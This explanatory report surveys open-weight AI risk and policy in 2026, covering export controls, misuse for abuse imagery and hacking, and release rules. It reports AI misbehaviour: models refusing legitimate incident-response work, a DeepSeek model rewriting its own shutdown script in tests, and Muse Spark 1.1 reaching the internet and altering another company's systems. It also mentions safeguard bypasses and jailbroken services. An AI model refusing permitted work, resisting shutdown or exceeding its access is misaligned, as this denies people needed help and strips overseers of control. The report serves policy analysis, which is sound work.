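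### The export-control directive of June 2026

The US government's strongest attempt to contain a hosted model began on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners three days earlier. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

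Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts.

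Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could show how to exploit the flaw in question. If so, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, although Anthropic ran these tests itself.

The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and faster reports of serious bypasses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

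The legal question is whether Anthropic exports a model when a foreigner uses it through a hosted service. The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It often sends such letters about chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

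Under the export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the giver "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot's user receives only answers and never sees the weights or code. The department decided in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

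The Commerce Department could reply that giving users access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because they can distil the model from its answers. The essay compares this to software sold in machine-readable form. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the original code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners do not cover such software.

Rozenshtein finds the government's case somewhat more plausible because some answers might count as controlled technology, such as those that help someone build cyberattack tools. That would support a ban on certain answers more easily than a ban on all foreign users. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls, but controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, since ordinary users never receive the weights.

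No court decided whether the government had exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, made that claim in a lawsuit filed on 23 June, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

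### Is the delay worth its cost?

Supporters of containment argue that even a few months' delay lets defenders fix software before attackers have an equally good tool, and that chip controls and action against distillation could lengthen the delay. Anthropic supports both measures, along with compulsory safety testing.

Critics answer that trying to deny China the technology has already failed. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls. They think the controls may even have encouraged China to develop cheap, open alternatives. But nobody can know whether the gap would have narrowed faster without the controls. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* takes the more moderate view that controls can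 gain time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that other countries learned from the June directive not to depend on American AI. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and promoted it as a model that no border could cut off. Z.ai must have built the model before it knew of the directive, so the directive could have affected only the release's timing and advertising. The damage to trust is more plausible, because customers worldwide lost a product within hours for reasons the government had not made public.

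That episode also supports the objection that containment concentrates power. If only a few companies hold the most capable models, those companies and their governments decide who may use them. Days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for giving the government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. The directive came without a published standard or an outside assessment.

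Supporters also worry about concentrated power, but mainly in authoritarian governments. Amodei's worst case is a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Closed American weights would help prevent this only if China needed to copy them. Chip controls address this risk more directly, because they limit what China can train by itself.

Keeping weights closed therefore looks weak against China, which can develop, distil and perhaps steal models. It works better against a small criminal group that can do none of these things, but only until a developer in any country publishes a good enough model. At the lag measured in 2026, that gives defenders about five months. To give them longer, the United States would have to slow the open-weight developers or persuade them to withhold their weights too.

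## Do open weights help attackers more than defenders?

Withholding weights would deprive defenders of the models too, so it matters which side gains more from them. Open weights clearly help people who make sexual abuse imagery more than they help the victims. In hacking, the balance depends on how quickly a defender can act. A technology company's security team may gain a lot, while a small hospital may mostly see more attacks. In biology, the concern is based on tests and forecasts rather than recorded harm, but defenders would be much slower to act.

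### Sexual imagery

Evidence of harm from open-weight models is strongest for child sexual abuse imagery. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material online and works to get it removed, judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic child sexual abuse, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF found 6,310 illegal AI images in the first half of 2026, compared with about 4,500 in all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (2026).

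These totals cover all AI tools, but the IWF calls open-source models offenders' "tool of choice", consistent with what Casper and colleagues reported. On offenders' forums, its analysts saw users warn each other against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the provider might trace them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use such services. These offenders want a model they can run privately and without filters, which a weight release provides. On one forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 customised models, some of which imitated the appearance of known victims.

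The growth figures are less certain. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. But many more open-source video models became available in 2025, which probably explains part of the increase in videos.

Open-weight image generators have also made it easy to produce fake pictures of real adults. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most were small add-ons that adapt a general image generator to one person's appearance. Some makers needed only about 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a home computer. Of the roughly 2,000 deepfake models the researchers examined more closely, 96% targeted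 women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Uploads of these models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the weights of its image generator Flux. By December, 44% of that month's Flux add-ons in the study targeted identifiable people. The timing suggests that this one release noticeably increased misuse. But Hawkins and colleagues studied only the models' descriptions and download counts. For ethical reasons, they generated no images. Nobody knows how many abusive pictures the 15 million downloads produced.

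People can also use a closed model to do this kind of harm on a huge scale. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women within days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, put the total at about 3 million over 11 days, including 23,000 images of children. It based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's 4.6 million images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

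The 23,000 figure can't be compared with the IWF's count, because the nonprofit estimated everything Grok had produced, including images that may have been legal, while the IWF counts only illegal material its analysts have seen. Still, the Grok case shows that a hosted model with weak safeguards can reach far more casual users than a model they have to download and set up. The main difference is that a company can restrict a hosted model after release, as X did with the feature on 14 January. Users could reportedly still undress people with the separate Grok app, but xAI could have stopped that too. Black Forest Labs has no such control over downloaded copies of Flux.

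### Malware and intrusions

There is less evidence on hacking, and it is less informative about downloaded weights. Google's security researchers have described several cases, most recently in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated another case, and Lawfare discusses an attacker who appeared to have little skill.

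| Case | Model | How the attacker reached it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL, malware used by the Russian state-backed group APT28 | Qwen2.5-Coder, open-weight | Hugging Face's hosted service | The malware asked the model for commands to steal documents |
| Chinese-speaking attacker investigated by Unit 42 | DeepSeek, open-weight | DeepSeek's own API | The AI's attacks failed, but the attacker's manual ones succeeded |
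| Criminals with an exploit for an unknown flaw | Unknown, but probably not Gemini | Unknown | Google may have stopped the attack before it began |
| PROMPTSPY, Android malware | Gemini, closed | Google's API | The malware used the model to operate infected phones |
| Xanthorox, a criminal AI service | Advertised as an independent model | Jailbroken commercial services | Customers were really using other companies' models |
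| Low-skill attacker discussed by Lawfare | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed | Hosted services | Claude wrote exploit code and collected data |

In both cases that involved a known open-weight model, the attacker used it through a hosted service. The hosts could have blocked the requests, as the provider of a closed model could. These cases show that open-weight models are useful to attackers, but not that the attackers needed the weights.

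In Unit 42's case, the attacker connected DeepSeek to an AI agent and sent it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. When the first program it targeted proved too hard to exploit, the agent looked for a better target by itself. It chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and found three outdated copies, but login requirements stopped it. The same attacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

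Unit 42 thinks the attacker chose DeepSeek because it had few safety controls. OpenAI's safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and OpenAI had disabled an account it believed was connected to the campaign. A hosted DeepSeek service with stricter safeguards might have stopped the attacker too, at least until they found another model.

*Lawfare* argues that the low-skill attacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on their own computer. This is plausible because open-weight models have usually caught up within months, but *Lawfare* is predicting this rather than reporting an attack.

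### Why private use is hard to count

Most reports of AI misuse come from companies such as Google and Anthropic that read their own logs, which don't cover models run on private computers.

Victims usually cannot identify the model either. Google recognised AI-written code in the criminals' exploit by its textbook style, many explanatory notes and made-up severity score, but could not tell which model had written it. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) about the July intrusion into its systems, it did not know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI then disclosed that its models were responsible. If the attacker had been a criminal with a downloaded model, no developer would have had records to check.

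Unit 42 learned how the attacker worked only by accident, when the AI agent opened a file server in the attacker's main folder. The server exposed passwords for AI services, lists of targets and logs of the attacks. A more careful attacker might have left no sign of which model they used.

The public record therefore makes hosted models look more important to attackers than they are. There may still be few hidden attacks with private models, because hosted models are often more capable and require no special hardware. But the IWF's findings suggest that offenders switch to private models when they fear being traced, and professional hackers have the same reason to switch.

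### What defenders do with open weights

The July 2026 intrusion is also a detailed example of an open-weight model helping a defender. Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first turned to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). The staff had to submit real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

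Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so none of the attack data, which included stolen passwords and keys, had to leave the company. It reports that the analysis took hours, when it would usually take days.

Supporters of open weights often cite this case, but it is only one case, and defenders had a closed alternative. SC Media notes that OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted defenders access to their most capable hacking models. Such access might have avoided the refusals, but a company under attack may not have time to apply, and it would still have to send its data to an outside provider. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

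The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face also helps attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Closed models are not reliably safe either. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request.

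Defenders also have less obvious uses for open weights. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can keep sensitive data there and continue working when its internet connection fails. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which cannot wait for answers from a distant data centre. Outside researchers can also study a model's weights directly. Much of what we know about how easily fine-tuning removes refusals comes from researchers who downloaded models and tried it.

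Open-weight models can also help repair software. Cisco has released a family called Antares that searches code for vulnerabilities. But some of the largest repair efforts use closed models. Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, which uses Gemini, to fix them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing also relied on a closed model. Open weights probably matter most to defenders whom the leading companies have not vetted or who cannot share their data.

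### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

These arguments became a public dispute when Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and other technology companies signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign.

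Much of the letter is about competition and American leadership, but it also argues that openness improves security. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. Many teams can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they go wrong. The letter admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

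Hugging Face's experience supports the point about defenders' access, but the letter includes no data on how many attacks open weights have prevented or made possible. Its comparison with open-source software also holds only in part. Most users of an open-source program want fixes for its flaws because the fixes protect them, but people misusing an open-weight model have no reason to install a safer version.

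Dario Amodei replied within days in Anthropic's statement opposing a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. But he took the letter to claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He disputed both claims and thought the opposite at least as likely.

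The letter is more cautious than Amodei's summary of it. It says openness "may be" an important path to safety, but never says outright that defenders gain more than attackers. In practice, the letter and Amodei disagree mostly about what to do while the answer is unknown. The letter warns against "premature restrictions", while Amodei wants compulsory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

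Amodei's main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The argument is serious because it doesn't depend on attackers being cleverer or more numerous than defenders. But Amodei gives no evidence that any current model can do this, and the Active Site laboratory trial doesn't settle the question because it was too small and its models are now too old.

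Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, and Anthropic makes its money selling access to closed ones. Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though, since OpenAI has much the same business as Anthropic but signed the letter.

### How quickly can defenders respond, and who pays?

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the AI systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that fast. Each is partly right. Defenders can reuse a system against many attacks, but some adapt more slowly than attackers, and the size of that gap varies by type of harm.

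| | Sexual imagery | Software flaws | Pandemic virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs besides the model | A home computer and some photographs | A computer and a vulnerable target | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
| What defence requires | Finding and removing every copy | A fix that every user installs | Vaccine trials, factories and distribution |
| How AI helps defenders | It detects some of the images | It finds flaws and writes fixes | It speeds up design more than the later steps |
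| Who bears most of the cost | The victims | Organisations that use the software | Governments and the public |

Victims of fake sexual images have hardly any way to defend themselves with AI, even if they have access to the same model as the offender. Children in Britain can use a service called Report Remove to have explicit images of themselves blocked online. By early October 2026, it had already received more reports of faked or manipulated images than in all of 2025. But blocking an image does not undo the harm, and an offender with a private model can make another.

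Delangue's argument is strongest for software, because once a programmer fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the program can install the fix. A model that finds flaws can therefore protect a very large number of people. But installing the fix is often the slow part. The developers of n8n had already fixed the flaws that Unit 42's attacker tried to exploit, yet the AI agent found three outdated copies after probing about 40 systems, most of which did not respond.

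A better model does not remove the delay in installing security updates. A large cloud company can update thousands of servers automatically, while a hospital may have to test each update on old equipment that it cannot easily switch off. Open weights help well-staffed organisations defend themselves, but leave slower ones facing better-equipped attackers. Everyone else has to install updates faster once a model is released, and the developer that released it does not pay for that work.

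Vaccines take longer still. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but Western countries approved the first vaccines only about eleven months after the sequence was published. Producing and distributing enough doses took much longer. Amodei's "multi-year" estimate is therefore too long for a first vaccine, but reasonable for protecting most of the world's population. A better model could save little design time, because design took only days. It might help plan trials or run factories, but people would still have to carry out the work.

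Governments could shorten the delay by stockpiling protective equipment, improving ventilation and keeping vaccine factories ready. These measures work against many viruses, so governments don't have to know which one an attacker would choose. But governments have to pay for them years in advance, while an open-weight model can spread within days of its release.

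## Which rules govern release, and what can they achieve?

Rules on open weights have to apply mainly before release, because nobody can recall the files afterwards, but few current rules do. The European Union requires developers to assess the largest models before release, while the United States has mostly left published weights unregulated. China has drafted export controls under which publishing a powerful model would be easier than installing it privately for a foreign customer. DeepSeek has adopted its own policy, but how strict that policy is depends on what other developers release.

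### The European exemption and its limit

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A developer that offers one in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and a description of the model's design, and if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use according to a company's number of users, so Meta's Llama licence, which does not automatically cover companies with more than 700 million users, would not qualify.

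The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open.

Some important open-weight models fall below that line. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and by the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek's V3, the model on which it built R1, the company's own figures give:

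6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities, but it has to designate each one individually.

From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act concentrates on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to later users, because open models are hard to monitor after release.

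These duties rarely apply to the people who misuse a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than about a third of the original computing power. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Act can therefore keep a capability from new actors only if an assessment or an order from the Commission leads a developer to delay or withhold the weights.

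### American rules and proposals

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered some closed models' weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have narrowed the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

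Published weights remain outside export controls because American export rules generally don't cover technology anyone can freely obtain. The Commerce Department can make exceptions. In 2020 it issued a rule to control online files for 3D-printing guns, seven years after the Liberator, a 3D-printed pistol, appeared online. A similar exception for weights would require American developers to get a licence before publishing, though they would probably challenge it as a restriction on free speech. Just Security warns that developers would also have to check their customers' identities, which would destroy open access, and that the controls would do little to prevent misuse inside the United States.

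In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for AI models. The government has disclosed little about the review, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, both American and Chinese, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy considers the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to take part risks export controls like those the government imposed on Anthropic in June.

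Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model, reached the internet because a security test was set up incorrectly, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the reported exclusion is real, publishing the weights would exempt the newer model from review, even though it would also give Meta less control over the model.

Officials have also considered restricting Chinese models. MacCarthy reports that some suggested export controls and other measures in retaliation for distillation. Lawfare mentions the sanctions Scott Bessent had raised and a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The industry's July letter opposed broad restrictions of this kind. All of these were still proposals in late summer 2026. Any of them would mainly affect American companies that use Chinese models, since a hacker in another country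 could still download the weights.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse against critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

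The draft also covers technology for very large models. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists three of the draft's tests: training that took 10²⁶ calculations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten in certain assessments. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, enough to meet the second test.

But the draft rules would give open release special treatment. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), an article from China's state news agency, reports that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, so they could export almost as soon as they applied. Technology that is already public and access through an app or API would be exempt. A company that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would need an ordinary licence. If the final rules follow the draft,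 Moonshot could publish a restricted model worldwide more easily than it could install it for one foreign bank.

Publishing a purpose-built malware generator would presumably still break the ban, because an automatic licence makes sense only for restricted technology. How the rules would apply to a general coding model is much less clear. Moonshot's model remained good at exploiting software flaws despite the company's filtering. A narrow definition of a vulnerability-finding tool would therefore miss the most capable ones, while a broad definition could cover almost every good coding model.

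The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register some exports of the listed technologies in advance. The commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), lists sales of the technology, licences to use it abroad and foreign takeovers, but does not mention open releases.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro during the consultation, and GLM-5.3's weights also became public, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The exemption for public technology would leave both models outside the final rules. Controls on later models would only limit access abroad, so they would not keep a capability from a criminal in China.

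### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on when it will release a model's weights. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves without permission. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gives each model a separate tier for each risk. A model with modest average scores can still face strict conditions if it is good at hacking.

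| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of the risk against DeepSeek's red lines, protective measures, tests without hosted safeguards, and approval from its ethics committee |
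| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

At L2, DeepSeek must also consider a staged release and prioritize safeguards that still work once the weights are public, according to the journalist 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

DeepSeek will test every open-weight candidate without the filters that surround its hosted service, because a model can behave worse without them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in recent tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

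Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model in January that scores 80 out of 100 for hacking and poses little risk in the other three areas. The score is invented to show how the tiers work. In practice, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of a single score.

| Month | What other developers do | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | Tier of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Nothing new | 60 | 80 | L3 |
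| March | An American company launches a better closed model | 60 | 95 | L2 |
| June | A rival publishes a better open-weight model | 85 | 95 | L1 |

In January, DeepSeek could publish its model only with a documented safety margin. By June, the ordinary assessment is enough, even though the model's capabilities are the same and even if DeepSeek has done nothing to make it safer.

The June change makes sense in terms of marginal risk, since attackers can already download a better model. The March change is harder to defend, because it relaxes the conditions for publishing a model without safeguards when a closed model with safeguards launches.

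A developer could also avoid the strictest tier by waiting. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking. A model with its abilities would probably have been L3 under DeepSeek's tiers in June 2026, when Mythos 5 came out, but would have dropped to L2 once OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-6 Astra.

DeepSeek's red lines could stop this gradual loosening, because they describe outcomes to avoid regardless of how capable other models are. DeepSeek also commits to recording how much each model adds to the cumulative risk, and to holding back any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. But the red-line analysis is compulsory only at L2 and L3, so a model that would fail it could still reach L1, where the ordinary assessment is the only check before release.

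Outsiders will find it hard to check DeepSeek's release decisions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the ethics committee will have at least seven members from the company's own teams, including management and product staff, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek says it will publish a summary of its tests and its reasons for each release, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company has not promised to publish the full safety-margin analysis. The journalist 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

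### What if one capable developer abroad does not take part?

Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. This is still the main difficulty for national rules. *Red Lines* (June 2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights.

| Measure | When it acts | Whom it could keep from the capability | If a developer abroad publishes anyway |
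|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on domestic use | After release | Law-abiding firms and some casual users | It still restricts them, but not determined attackers |
| Mandatory testing | Before release | Everyone, if a failed test blocks publication | It cannot block that model, but governments can test it and warn defenders |
| Staged release | Before release | Everyone, until the last stage | The delay ends when an equally good model appears |
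| Controls on hosting | After release | People who need a download site or rented chips | It still makes large models harder to use, until users find a foreign host |

**A ban on domestic use** would have the most obvious gap, because it would not apply abroad. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who says an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad kept downloading. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material, although some criminals ignore those laws. A ban would push dangerous models onto less reliable sites and put off casual users. But the comparison with guns is weak, because seizing a gun removes it from circulation, while a single surviving copy of a model can be copied for everyone who wants it.

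A ban on every model from China would also deny defenders models like GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used after the July break-in. Banning only specific models that had failed a safety test would do less damage.

**Mandatory testing** could stop a dangerous release before anyone had a copy, if the government could block models that failed. Some critics call it pointless for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can bypass a closed model's safeguards too. A better answer is to test the model without its hosted safeguards, as DeepSeek does. Testing it after hostile fine-tuning as well would come closer to measuring what an attacker would have.

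A testing law that applied only to American developers would leave foreign weights available. It might even increase their use, because many governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build their own models. Just Security argues that simply ending American open-weight development would lead them to adopt Chinese models and probably would not slow China down. MacCarthy would therefore require every developer to pass the tests before entering the American market. Moonshot would then have a reason to cooperate if it wanted American customers, but a developer that gave its weights away and earned its money elsewhere would have little reason to do so.

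**Staged release** depends even more on other developers. A company might offer its model only as a hosted service for five months, then share the weights with approved researchers, then publish them. If a rival published the weights of an equally good model in the second month, the remaining delay would protect hardly anyone. A short hosted stage can still be useful because it gives outsiders time to test the model and warn defenders, as the British and American AI institutes did with Kimi K3.

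**Controls on hosting** depend least on the developer's cooperation, because a government can regulate hosting companies in its own territory. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) opposes export controls that don't achieve their aims, but agrees that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

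Hosts are either download sites such as Hugging Face, which distribute the files, or cloud companies, which rent out the chips to run them. A download site can remove a banned model and the "uncensored" versions made from it. A cloud company can check its customers and refuse to offer the model, though it may not know what customers run on rented machines. These controls work best for very large models such as Kimi K3. They do little to stop people from running a small model on a home computer or renting chips in a country without such rules.

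MacCarthy concludes that the gaps abroad call for international cooperation, above all with China, on a narrow set of shared dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The two governments set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026. China could close much of the gap on its own by regulating all of its developers. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The October draft does not go that far, since it would license open releases automatically.
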